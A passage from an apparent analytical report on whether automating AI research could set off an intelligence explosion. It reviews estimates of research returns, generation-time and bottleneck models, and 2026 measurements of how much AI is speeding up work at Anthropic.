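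The central estimates of *r* were between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models, but the uncertainty was large. The 90% interval, the range that has a 90% probability of containing *r* according to the analysis, was 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The intervals for the other two fields were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. Both include values below 1, so the data for those fields are compatible with a fizzle.

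These intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because they leave out several problems with the data and the model:

- **Growing compute.** AI companies had more computing power every year, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra machines. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helps a lot in large training runs but relatively little in small ones. If compute stopped growing, *r* would probably be lower than the historical data suggest.
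- **Papers as a stand-in for labour.** Language models use "residual connections", an idea heavily inspired by work in computer vision, but a count of papers on language misses the people who developed it. The resulting error could go in either direction, depending on whether the missing research grew faster or slower than the research in the count.
- **A single growth rate.** Ho and Whitfill didn't have a year-by-year record of software quality, so they assumed that it had improved at a constant rate. They suspect that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped it up.
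- **Improvements after the main training.** Most estimates ignore better tools and additional training of finished models. Including them would raise *r*.
- **The wrong kind of efficiency.** The number of AI researchers that a company can run depends on how efficiently they run, but the estimates use training efficiency.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't rely on papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved about threefold. If compute accounts for two thirds of the research effort and staff for the rest, *r* is about 0.96, just below the threshold. This method has a similar flaw. OpenAI also uses ideas from outside researchers, whose numbers have probably grown more slowly than its own, so counting them would raise *r*.

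All these figures assume that compute keeps up with labour. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute stopped growing, their estimates could all fall to a third of their values, which would put them all below 1. But in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) got opposite answers from two versions of their model on whether labour can replace compute.

Forethought starts with estimates for individual kinds of software, which range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. It raises the range to about 1 to 4 to allow for new capabilities and improvements after training, then lowers it to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware stays fixed. Both adjustments are educated guesses. A companion piece, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), puts the chance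 that better software alone would be enough to keep progress accelerating at about 50%, unless people chose to slow it down.

These sources aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. Davidson is an author of the Forethought report, the companion piece and the paper by Chan and colleagues, and all three rely heavily on data from Epoch AI, the research group that published Ho and Whitfill's work. The value of *r* is probably around 1, which leaves it unclear whether the feedback loop would speed up. Ho and Whitfill think that more analysis of the same historical data would add little. They suggest experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and comparing how many improvements they find.

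Another approach is to measure how useful AI is to researchers now. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would start to accelerate on its own if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the gain has been about 9% per point, though it has been rising. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) says the most uncertain link in the model is how more capable AI affects the pace of algorithmic progress, and that a long and rapid acceleration is still possible.

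### Why r can't stay above 1

An estimate of *r* applies only to the period it comes from. World population is an example. More people could farm more land and also invent better ways of farming, so food production more than doubled whenever the population did. Davidson and colleagues find that the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and that the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. So *r* was above 1 for most of two thousand years, but the failure of von Foerster's formula showed that it no longer is.

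The same must eventually happen with AI, because no amount of research can get unlimited performance out of a fixed number of chips. Nobody knows how far away the limit is, but Forethought, like Chalmers, doubts that it is just above the human level. One of its reasons is that AI training uses far more computation than a brain does while growing up, which suggests plenty of room for improvement. Because there is a limit, an explosion is more likely if AI research is automated early, while many improvements are left to find.

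### Faster than exponential doesn't mean infinite

With Chan and colleagues' numbers, software quality becomes infinite after about 19 months, only two months after progress reaches ten times its starting speed. They know this can't happen, since some problems have to be solved in order and hardware speed is limited. Ord shows that the infinity comes mostly from the form of the equation.

In the standard equation, growth is either exponential or slower, or it reaches infinity by a particular date. Other equations allow growth in between, where each doubling comes faster than the one before but the quantity is finite on every date. Ord's main example is dA/dt = A log A, where *A* is software quality. This equation could apply if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew. Software quality could then rise from 10 to 100 in the first year, and to 10,000,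 100 million and 10<sup>16</sup> in the next three.

Only a narrow range of equations behaves this way, so this might be just a mathematical curiosity if improvement were continuous. But AI improves in steps. A company has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and deploy it before the new system can improve anything. Ord calls this delay the "generation time", a term also used for epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

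Suppose that *A* starts at 1 and that each generation takes a year and adds A<sup>2</sup>. The values are then 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. *A* remains finite at any given date, because each step adds a finite amount and only finitely many steps have happened by then. If the same improvement happened continuously, *A* would be infinite after one year.

For *A* to become infinite by some date, the system has to go through infinitely many generations before then, so the generations must keep getting shorter. If they take a year, six months, three months and so on, halving each time, infinitely many fit into two years. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but too slowly. Only about 12,000 fit into ten years, and the total time grows without limit.

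Ord's theorem states that there is a singularity if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.
- Software quality grows past every limit if the steps continue forever.

The second condition is easy to meet. Adding 1 to *A* in each generation is enough, and so is adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on. But no amount of improvement per generation can make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. A singularity therefore depends much more on the speed of the loop than on the size of each improvement.

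The doubling time, which most forecasts use, can be misleading. If a company releases a new system every six months, and successive systems improve on their predecessors by factors of two, four and 16, the doubling time falls from six months to three and then to six weeks. If the pattern continues, the doubling time will keep falling towards zero, but the generation time will stay at six months, so there is no singularity. Yudkowsky drew the same distinction with Fermi's reactor, where the delay before some of the neutrons appeared was as important as their number.

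### A floor on generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could fall to zero. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold in seconds, but this changes only a small part of what makes it good at research. Better training methods take months to have an effect, and a successor to the machines that now print the most advanced chips could take decades to develop. AI might greatly shorten each of these loops, but each probably has some minimum time.

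Forethought is more hopeful about shortening training. If a training run takes two months and training methods become 30 times as efficient, a company could use part of the gain to finish in a third of the time and the rest to train a system with ten times the effective compute. Forethought suggests that repeating this could eventually bring training time close to zero. Ord agrees that each step is possible but expects a limit to how short training can get.

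If there is a floor and each generation improves the software by about the same percentage, Ord thinks an explosion could go through four phases, which he numbers from 0:

- In phase 0, people do the research and AI improves exponentially.
- In phase 1, AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so progress accelerates.
- In phase 2, the generation time reaches its floor. Progress is exponential again, but much faster than before.
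- In phase 3, AI approaches the limits of what is possible with its hardware and methods, and progress levels off.

This sequence seems more believable than a curve that goes to infinity. It also better matches what people fear, because the danger comes from phases 1 and 2 and doesn't require a singularity.

A floor on generation time would also affect the earlier calculation, in which the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks. Large training runs now take three months or more. If improved systems could start work only once every three months, and progress began at the same speed, the 512-fold improvement would take about 27 months instead of 17 under the equation and exponents that Chan and colleagues use. The three-month floor would rule out a singularity.

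Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out that growth is heading for a singularity, because that depends on how the process behaves as capability keeps rising. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30%, and kept rising by ten percentage points a month, AI would never become infinitely capable, even though the early figures would look like the start of a singularity. He suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times, which are easier to interpret.

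### What is actually growing?

Intelligence is hard to measure, so the standard model counts AI researchers instead. This makes the mathematics manageable, but the model then describes what Ord calls an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labour explosion. In the simplest version, the same computers run more and more AIs, which never become any cleverer.

More researchers aren't always a substitute for better ones. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world. Chan and colleagues similarly note that a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, an AI that got cleverer as well as cheaper could improve faster than the model predicts. Ord therefore considers the model something of a lower bound, since the AIs could choose whichever kind of improvement helped most. But that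 holds only if the first AIs are able to make the discoveries the model assumes, and if more of them can keep finding improvements.

Measuring intelligence directly would create other problems, because the shape of the growth curve depends on the scale. Researchers rate chess programs on the Elo scale, where progress has been roughly linear. But Elo is based on the logarithm of a program's odds of winning, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether AI is improving exponentially without naming the measure.

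A singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale, since if a number becomes infinite, so does its logarithm. But some measures can reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. For example, an AI that makes one mistake in every 100 tasks might improve to one in 1,000 and then to none. The average number of tasks between mistakes is now infinite, but in that last step the AI's score has only risen from 99.9% to 100%. METR's time horizon, a widely used measure based on the length of tasks AI can complete, has a similar weakness. An infinite time horizon would mean that AI could reliably do the kinds of task in METR's tests, but it might still be less creative than a person or slower to learn.

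Cunningham and colleagues worry about a related gap, in which AI could become extremely good at making training more efficient without getting much better at science or business. The loop would then speed up, but people outside the AI companies might notice little change.

### The recursive reproduction number

Epidemiologists have a counterpart to the *k* of Fermi's reactor: a disease's reproduction number, the average number of people that each patient infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

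**R = χ × a ÷ σ**

Here *a* is how strongly more capable AI could raise the productivity of research, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. The new term is χ, the share of the potential gain that remains after testing, training and everything else a company has to do before an improvement reaches the next system. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles if *R* is above 1, and its effect fades if *R* is below 1.

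In the standard model, *a* is λ and σ is β, so *R* equals *r* if every gain survives and is lower if some are wasted. With an *r* of 1.39, progress accelerates if all the gains survive, but if only 70% do, *R* is 0.97 and progress doesn't accelerate. A company whose AI writes excellent research proposals could therefore stay below the threshold because its staff can't check them quickly enough.

Burtsev distinguishes fast progress from self-amplifying progress. More money, chips or researchers can make AI improve faster without changing *R*, because in the basic model gains come faster but easy ideas also run out faster. A company can therefore make very rapid progress while *R* is below 1. *R* can also pass 1 without anyone noticing, because the acceleration is very slight at first. To tell whether progress is self-amplifying, someone would have to measure whether each improvement in AI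 makes the next one easier to achieve, which a graph of benchmark scores can't show.

The length of each cycle also limits the speed. If *R* is 2 and an improvement takes six months to feed back into research, its effect can at most double every six months, no matter how many researchers the company adds. This applies Ord's argument about generation time to the start of an explosion instead of its end.

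Burtsev also simulates what happens as the ideas within a given approach to AI run out. Without any feedback, the simulated AI reaches roughly human level after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. Weak feedback, with *R* always below 1, barely changes the first date but brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. With very strong feedback, AI reaches human level after 4.5 years and superintelligence less than six months later. *R* then falls below 1 as the remaining improvements get harder to find, though a new approach to AI could push it up again. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different possibilities rather than from data, so these dates aren't forecasts. But they show that feedback can shorten the time between human-level AI and superintelligence much more than the time it takes to reach human level.

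The model also covers several companies at once. If an improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 units of further improvement at the same company and 0.5 at the other, which copies it, each company alone is below the threshold, but together they have an *R* of 1.2. In Burtsev's simulations, three groups that shared their work freely went from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while three secretive laboratories took 6.1 years despite putting in more effort. This result also depends on made-up values, but it means that checking each company separately could miss an explosion across the whole industry.

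## What could slow the loop: compute, data and work that must be done in order

The simplest growth equations include researchers but almost nothing else a research project needs. AI researchers also need chips for experiments and data for training, and some of their work can't start until other work has finished. If the chips, data or earlier work fall far enough behind, a company could have millions of AI researchers and no useful work for most of them.

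### Compute for experiments

Most ideas about how to train AI need testing, which uses a lot of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the compute OpenAI used for R&D in 2024 went on the final training of its models. The rest went on experiments and other training that didn't directly shape a released product.

An explosion driven by software alone would multiply the researchers but not the chips, so a lot depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists distinguish between substitutes and complements. Machines and workers are substitutes on a farm, because a farmer can harvest a field with a few machines or many workers. Vans and drivers are complements, because a delivery company with ten vans gains almost nothing from a hundredth driver.

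The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company shifts its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Suppose that a laboratory adds AI researchers but no chips, and that labour and compute matter equally at the start. The standard formula then gives these increases in total research effort:

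| Increase in researchers | Elasticity of 2 (substitutes) | Elasticity of 1 (borderline) | Elasticity of 0.5 (complements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 30 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| 1,000 times | 266 times | 32 times | 1.998 times |

In the last column, research effort never quite doubles, however many researchers the laboratory adds.

According to Whitfill and Wu, if labour and compute are substitutes, the familiar condition applies, and progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. In the borderline case, only labour's share of the research effort counts towards λ. With the averages that Chan and colleagues used for λ and β, that share would have to be more than 72% for progress to accelerate. It may be much lower, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up only about a third of the cost of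 training models. If labour and compute are complements, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed staff of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

To find out which case applies, they looked at what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. A company that can replace labour with compute should respond by buying far more compute per employee, and the four companies did. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

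Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, allowing that experiments may have to grow with the largest models to show anything useful about how those models will behave. Instead of raw computation, they counted how many experiments each company could run at close to the size of the largest training runs. The elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

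The same purchases can support opposite conclusions because the two versions use different prices. In both, compute took up a growing share of what the companies spent. The first version uses the price of a unit of computation, which was falling, so the extra spending looks like a switch from labour to something cheaper. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which was rising faster than wages. If companies spent more on such experiments anyway, they probably couldn't do without them.

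Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. The first uses better data, but accounting for the size of training runs reversed the answer, which shouldn't have changed if that version were right. The second also has a serious flaw. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. In effect, this fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the two inputs they were trying to study. With only 27 yearly observations from four companies, the results show that compute could prevent an explosion but give little indication of how likely that is.

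Better algorithms reduce the compute an experiment needs, but they make the largest training runs more powerful by the same proportion, so a company that needs experiments near that scale can't run any more of them. It could instead learn more from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size gave reliable answers, the company could run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size test. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this raises the ceiling on research effort only once, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Chan and colleagues think this is plausible, since researchers already make some predictions from very small training runs. AI might also find methods that rely less on compute, or improvements that need no experiments.

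Many past improvements help mainly in large training runs, so progress might stall if those runs stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that companies looked for these improvements because they expected to have more compute every year. If their compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit the computers they already had.

A company can also get more chips without waiting for new factories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Even if they took over all the rest, they would have three to five times as much. That would help for a while, but it wouldn't keep up with a workforce of AI researchers that doubled every few months. Those researchers would also run on chips that the company could otherwise use for experiments.

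### Research that can't happen all at once

Unlimited chips wouldn't remove every delay. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that two identical factories make twice as many robots as one, but two research teams may write the same paper.

The standard equations allow for some duplication by setting λ below 1, but they still assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, asks readers to imagine trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do this with today's tools, because they would have to devise, install and test improvements, probably in several rounds, each building on the last.

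Better tools could shorten the process. With an accurate simulator of the production line, for instance, the engineers could test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", a term that also covers Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents. In his model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the supply of researchers or the ability to coordinate them. If a company's tools can usefully occupy only 10,000 agents, a million agents will get no more done than 10,000 would.

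Training could slow the loop because it is a long series of calculations, many of which depend on earlier results. Extra chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but beyond some point they don't make any single experiment finish sooner. The company also couldn't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's ten trillion weights could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2<sup>10 trillion</sup> possible models, far too many to store or test.

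The other is coordination. Researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Brooks's law to teams of people and AI. Under that law, the burden of communication grows with the square of the team's size. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, while a thousand form almost half a million.

AI agents can start with identical knowledge and share code and experimental records without years of training, so Trammell expects a large jump in coordination when they replace people. But that jump would happen only once, and identical agents also tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI teams are currently much less varied than human ones, though future AI teams could be more varied.

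What happens after full automation depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the number of effective researchers grows, it never holds them back, and the standard model is right.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it keep accelerating.

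An *r* above 1 is therefore still necessary for an explosion in Trammell's model, but it is no longer enough. Trammell thinks coordination usually kept up in the past because the number of researchers grew fairly slowly, so the historical data are of little help in predicting what would happen if that number grew a thousandfold in a year.

He proposes an experiment that could give a better answer. Researchers would set a well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently, and give it to larger and larger groups of AI agents for the same length of time. At some point, extra agents would mostly repeat work or get in one another's way. The researchers could then improve the agents' coordination tools and see how far that point moved. The design would have to separate poor coordination from running out of easy ideas, since both make extra agents less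 productive.

Trammell still thinks automating research will probably cause a technological explosion. AI researchers could become more intelligent as well as more numerous, and more intelligent researchers may need fewer rounds of trial and error. His argument is more damaging to forecasts of when an explosion would happen, because most of them leave out coordination.

### Training time

Large training runs now take three months or more, which limits how often a company can produce an entirely new model. Epoch AI finds that training time for the leading language models has grown by about 40% a year since 2020. It argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, a limit that companies would reach in about 2027 if the trend continued.

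During an explosion, companies would have a strong reason to reverse the trend toward longer training runs, because a model that took nine months to train would be out of date before it was finished. But longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in the scale of training since 2018. Shorter runs would mean less training for each model unless companies made up the difference with more chips or better algorithms.

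Companies can avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run. They can train it further on particular skills or give it better tools, and put each improved version to work at once. More efficient methods would also let a new model reach a given level of ability with less training. Chan and colleagues consider both workarounds possible but say that nobody knows how much they can help. Further training has already produced large gains, so three months is probably too long an estimate for the shortest useful loop. It may still be about right for improvements that require a new model, such as a different architecture.

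### Data

Language models learned most of what they know from text that people put on the internet. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 this supply is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. People can write new examples for models to learn from, but may struggle to demonstrate skills they don't have.

The main alternative is for models to produce their own training data. In mathematics, a model can attempt a problem thousands of times, check which answers are right, and learn from the attempts that worked. This method also suits programming, because a computer can run the code and test the result. No person has to know the solution in advance, so in principle the model can become better than the people it learned from.

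This works well only where checking is quick and reliable. Much of AI research meets that condition, as autoresearch showed. Biology often doesn't, because an experiment may take weeks and give an ambiguous result. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to leave fields like biology far behind AI research than to prevent an intelligence explosion.

Views differ on how much past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most improvements credited to algorithms were really improvements in data. Some of these, such as removing low-quality text from training material, are mostly one-time gains. Others, such as designing better practice problems, are work that AI could increasingly do itself. An opposing view is that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, in which case data would be less of a limit.

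Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that data, compute and investment can continue to grow at roughly their present rates until 2030. This is a good reason not to expect progress to stop in 2028. But an explosion would need the supply of useful data to grow much faster than it does now, and the report only forecasts that existing trends will continue.

### Tasks that AI can't do

Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks applies to people as well as to computer programs. Say a research project takes people 100 days, and AI can do 90% of the work. If AI works ten times as fast as people, its share takes nine days and people's share still takes ten, so the project takes 19 days. If AI works a thousand times as fast, the project takes just over ten days. However fast AI gets, the project can't take less than ten days, so the maximum speedup is again tenfold.

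The limit rises if AI takes over some of that human share. If people do only 5% of the original work, the project can go up to 20 times as fast, and if they do 1%, up to 100 times. The same happens across a company, because as AI takes over more tasks, the staff can concentrate on the few that remain and finish them faster. An AI system that keeps learning new tasks therefore keeps raising the limit.

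The limit is also higher if the company can work around its slowest tasks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for the most research that a company could do with unlimited AI labour and a fixed human staff:

**maximum increase = (1 ÷ human-only share)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>**

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At 0, every task is indispensable and the formula gives the simple limits above. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61, which he takes from an economic model of AI automation:

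| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum increase if every task is indispensable | Maximum increase if σ is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

These are ceilings, and a company with a limited number of chips would stay far below the larger ones. But they show that a limit of ten holds only if AI's share of the work stays at 90% and nothing can make up for the remaining tasks.

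So the speed of automation matters more than the share at any one moment. Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the speed indirectly, by combining the growth in METR's time horizon (the length of task that AI can complete half the time) with the spread of lengths among 96 of METR's test tasks. On his central estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If 90% were already automated, one doubling would raise the share to 96% and a second would raise it to just over 98%. The strictest limit would rise from ten to about 25 and then to about 62.

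The time horizon has recently doubled about every 131 days, but increasing compute accounts for roughly half of that growth. If the number of chips stayed fixed and research continued at its recent pace, a doubling would take about nine months.

Tadepalli calculates separately whether automation is fast enough for an explosion and whether AI researchers are getting cheaper to run fast enough. If AI learns new tasks but doesn't get cheaper to run, the company has to spread the same number of AI researchers over more and more tasks. An explosion requires both measures to be above 1. The central estimate is 3.45 for automation but only 1.07 for running costs, so the supply of AI labour looks like a bigger problem than the tasks that only people can do.

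Both figures are very uncertain. When Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, both conditions held in 49% of them. Running costs alone prevented an explosion in 37%, automation alone in 7%, and both together in the remaining 7%. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, and including it could lower the 49%.

The estimate for automation also assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI. This is often true, but choosing which of two projects to pursue might take an experienced researcher an hour and still be harder to automate than a month of programming. If a few such short tasks prove hard to automate, growth in the time horizon will be little help in predicting when AI can do them. Chan and colleagues point to another model in which sufficiently fast automation overcomes such bottlenecks, but they know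 of no good data on which tasks will remain difficult.

Uneven ability could also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call "growth spurts". Suppose training a model consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress on that process may speed up sharply, but even if its cost falls to zero, training as a whole becomes only twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on the same chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

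### How the frictions fit together

All these frictions could weaken the link between more capable AI and faster research. Cunningham and colleagues build their model around this link. By "self-sustaining acceleration" they mean that AI keeps progress speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human staff and training compute. It can be temporary, so a company could have it for a year and then lose it when experiments became the bottleneck.

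Their main feedback loop has three links, and the strength of the loop is the product of all three:

1. More research effort leads to better algorithms. Both have recently grown about threefold a year, so doubling research effort roughly doubles the efficiency of the algorithms, and the strength of this link is about 1.
2. Better algorithms lead to more capable AI. Doubling their efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
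3. More capable AI adds to research effort. This is the least certain link.

For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, so that the company can double the efficiency of its algorithms again. This requirement gives the threshold of roughly 15% per point. The 9% figure for recent models assumes that a 16-point gain made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive. At that rate, 4.5 points add a little under 50%, which is too little to sustain the loop.

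The fourfold gain came from a survey of the engineers themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and each point is probably worth more now than it was at the start. The calculation is decent evidence that no self-sustaining acceleration occurred over that period, but much weaker evidence about the newest models.

Cunningham and colleagues seem more confident about uneven progress than about any other friction. They consider growth spurts likely, and in the near term they expect an acceleration in narrow, easily checked skills sooner than a general one. They also take compute limits seriously, for both experiments and training, and add that the economy might not grow fast enough to keep paying for more compute. Local opposition to data centers, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the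 first three months of 2026, could make this worse. They give arguments both for and against data being a bottleneck. In METR's note on the paper, two of its authors say that the evidence for any one of the technical bottlenecks isn't "overwhelming".

AI companies already have much of the information that would narrow this down. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient, what share of their technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide their research budgets between staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers. A company that spends sensibly will spend more on the inputs that contribute more, so its budget would show roughly how much each input matters. There are no public figures for the cost of running AI researchers.

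Cunningham and colleagues suggest settling the dispute over substitutes and complements with an experiment like the one Ho and Whitfill proposed, but with randomly chosen amounts of labour as well as compute. This would be expensive, though using AI agents instead of people would cut the cost. They also suggest a much cheaper version, in which companies ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. If managers said that doubling the researchers alone would achieve very little, that would strongly suggest that compute could stop an explosion.

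## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

AI companies hold most of the data on how far AI is speeding up their research, and in 2026 they published more of it than before. Their figures describe three different things:

- the share of the work that AI does
- the productivity of researchers, meaning how much more each of them gets done with AI's help
- the pace of AI progress, meaning how quickly the models themselves improve

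AI can take over a much larger share of research work while speeding up research only a little. Suppose that researchers spend 30% of their time writing code, and AI takes over all of it without using any of their time or compute. The researchers then get through only about 1.4 times as much work as before. If labour makes up a third of research effort and compute the rest, and the two are on the borderline between substitutes and complements, progress is about 13% faster.

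Only a rise in the pace that causes further rises would amount to an explosion.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has published the most figures. *When AI builds itself* says that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the company's new code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In an October securities filing, the company reported a share of over 90% for September. These figures measure the amount of code, so a thousand lines of routine tests count as much as a thousand lines that change how a model learns.

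Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of its R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February, is more informative. It comes from a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. Anthropic had its own models rate the work, so the numbers depend on how well Claude can judge its own work.

AI's share of tasks can also rise without AI replacing anyone. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of software error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, so without AI the work would probably not have happened. If people at a company keep doing the same 100 tasks and AI adds 35 that nobody would otherwise have done, AI's share is 26%.

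OpenAI and Google describe their use of AI without giving figures, so their statements can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as using AI assistance in "practically all parts of the company". Google says it uses AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task".

### How much more researchers get done

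In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. By the third quarter, according to the October filing, the figure was over 45 times. If engineers had become more than five times as productive in one quarter, the effect on Anthropic's models should have been obvious. More likely, the amount of code merged is no longer a good measure of productivity.

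Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, still thinks the eightfold figure is informative. Suppose that coding and other work each took half of a researcher's time, and that neither could replace the other. Even if coding became instant, researchers could do only twice as much of everything, so they would have no use for more than twice the code. An eightfold rise suggests that code can replace some of the other work, for example by letting people test more ideas instead of thinking harder about each one. Under standard economic assumptions, Kwa concludes that individual researchers are plausibly more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree, and the argument holds only if the extra code is worth having.

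Anthropic also polled 130 of its researchers in March 2026. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the Claude Mythos Preview model as they would have without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had reviewed a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence, because of its size, the framing of its questions and people's difficulty in estimating their own gains.

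Experiments would be better, but they have become harder to run. Many developers now have several AI agents working on different tasks at once, so the time one task takes no longer shows how much the AI helped (METR, 2026).

Tests of the models avoid the problem of asking people, though they measure what AI can do and not how much faster a company goes. Three from Anthropic stand out:

- **Speeding up training code.** Claude gets a program that trains a small model and has to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.
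- **A complete research project.** Agents had to find out how well a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.
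- **Choosing the next step.** Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

The last of these is the closest to research judgment, which Anthropic says its models still lack, but it is also the weakest evidence. Anthropic picked moments when the person had gone wrong, so a score of 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than its researchers. The rise between the two dates is more meaningful than either score.

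### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The best evidence on pace comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staff and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

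METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. The main evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

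METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined. News coverage made it sound broader, with AP (2026) reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its work substantially, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public wording was accurate but less informative than "about two" would have been.

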